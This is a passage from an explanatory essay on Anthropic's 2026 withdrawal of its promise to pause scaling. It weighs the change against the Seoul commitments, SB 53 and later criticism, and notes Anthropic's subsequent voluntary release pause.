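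Events since February 2026 are some evidence against Anthropic's worry that pausing would make a lab fall behind, at least for short pauses. OpenAI delayed Astra in August without obviously losing its place at the frontier, and within weeks Anthropic disclosed a training pause of its own. Meeting the hardest security requirements might take a pause closer to a year, which nobody has tested. Anthropic's worry is much more reasonable for a pause that long.

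Anthropic had also made its promise jointly with fifteen other developers in Seoul in 2024, when they agreed not to develop or deploy a model at all if they couldn't keep its risk below their thresholds. In version 2.2 of its policy, Anthropic said the policy helped satisfy those commitments. A company that keeps a promise its main competitors also made isn't necessarily acting alone, and it has grounds to demand that they keep it too. Version 3.0 is hard to reconcile with the Seoul agreement unless Anthropic sets its thresholds for intolerable risk very high.

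### Is it better to withdraw a promise than to break it?

Anthropic published the new policy and its reasons for the change, and kept the old versions available for comparison. For a lab that intends to continue regardless, changing the policy openly is clearly better than leaving the promise in place, which would mislead the public about what the lab would do in a crisis.

Critics reply that people had relied on the promise. Some employees may have joined Anthropic because of it. Governments had reason to rely on it too, since Anthropic says voluntary standards like its own helped shape early AI policy, including the laws in California and New York. Those laws mostly require developers to write and follow their own frameworks, so they protect the public only if the frameworks contain real commitments.

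Anthropic can answer that it always called the policy a living document. The old promise also had an exception that let Anthropic lower its own requirements if another developer passed a threshold without equivalent safeguards and became a serious danger. But that exception weakens the case for the change, because Anthropic already had a way to respond to a reckless rival. It removed the general duty to pause before any such rival had made that necessary.

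The pressures Anthropic described in 2026 were already known in 2023, when METR's original proposal discussed what a developer should do if its rivals carried on. Anthropic could have written a more limited promise then, and people would have known from the start how far to rely on it.

The company also had options between an open-ended pause and no pause at all. It could have kept the old rule for ASL-3, which it had found feasible at reasonable cost, and dropped the rule only for the levels it might be unable to reach. Or it could have promised to pause on its own for up to three months while it built safeguards and pressed its rivals to do the same. The company would be more likely to keep a promise with a time limit because it would know the most it could lose.

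### What a voluntary promise is worth

The critics' deeper objection is that a rule gives no assurance if labs break or rewrite it under pressure, because that is the only time anyone needs the assurance. Suppose half of all labs are cautious and would pause when necessary, and half are reckless and wouldn't. If labs can withdraw a promise to pause without consequences, both kinds will make it, and the public learns nothing from it. If the consequences are severe enough that all the cautious labs but only one in five reckless labs would make the promise, a lab that makes it has about an 83 percent chance (5 in 6) of being cautious.

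Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause with few consequences. The change drew criticism, but the company needed only its own board's approval, after consulting the Trust. Outsiders now have less reason to rely on other labs' promises to pause, because they have seen a company with a reputation for caution take one back.

SB 53 makes it slightly harder for developers to rewrite their rules, because they must publish and explain changes to the frameworks the law requires. But Anthropic treats its Responsible Scaling Policy as voluntary and complies with the law through separate documents. OpenAI now also uses a separate document, its Frontier Governance Framework, to comply. A lab can therefore put its most ambitious promises in a voluntary policy, which is harder to enforce than the documents required by law.

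Anthropic still faced criticism over the February change nine months later. On 18 November 2026, a statement organised by the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, called Anthropic "not a safe AI company" and accused it of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organisers also cited the withdrawn promise to pause. According to The Next Web, the signers ranged from safety researchers to people who want AI to advance faster, and included the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the psychologist Steven Pinker and Tegmark. The organisers counted more than 1,000 signatures within a week.

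Dario Amodei can defend Anthropic's record by pointing to what the company has done without having promised to. Twelve days after the statement, he announced that Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models, and he presented the pause as an example for rivals to follow. The pause is good evidence against the claim that Anthropic will never stop unless a rule forces it to.

In November, Anthropic told investors that it had met its threshold for a dramatic acceleration of AI research, which it had redefined in July. It went on developing more capable models, as its policy allows. Under version 2.2 of the policy, an earlier version, a model that accelerated research that much would have needed security against theft by states, and Anthropic had promised to restrict release and further training if it couldn't meet a required standard. The comparison isn't exact, because the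 old rule applied to particular models and Anthropic hasn't named one that crossed the new threshold. But the promise would probably have started to matter within a year of Anthropic withdrawing it.
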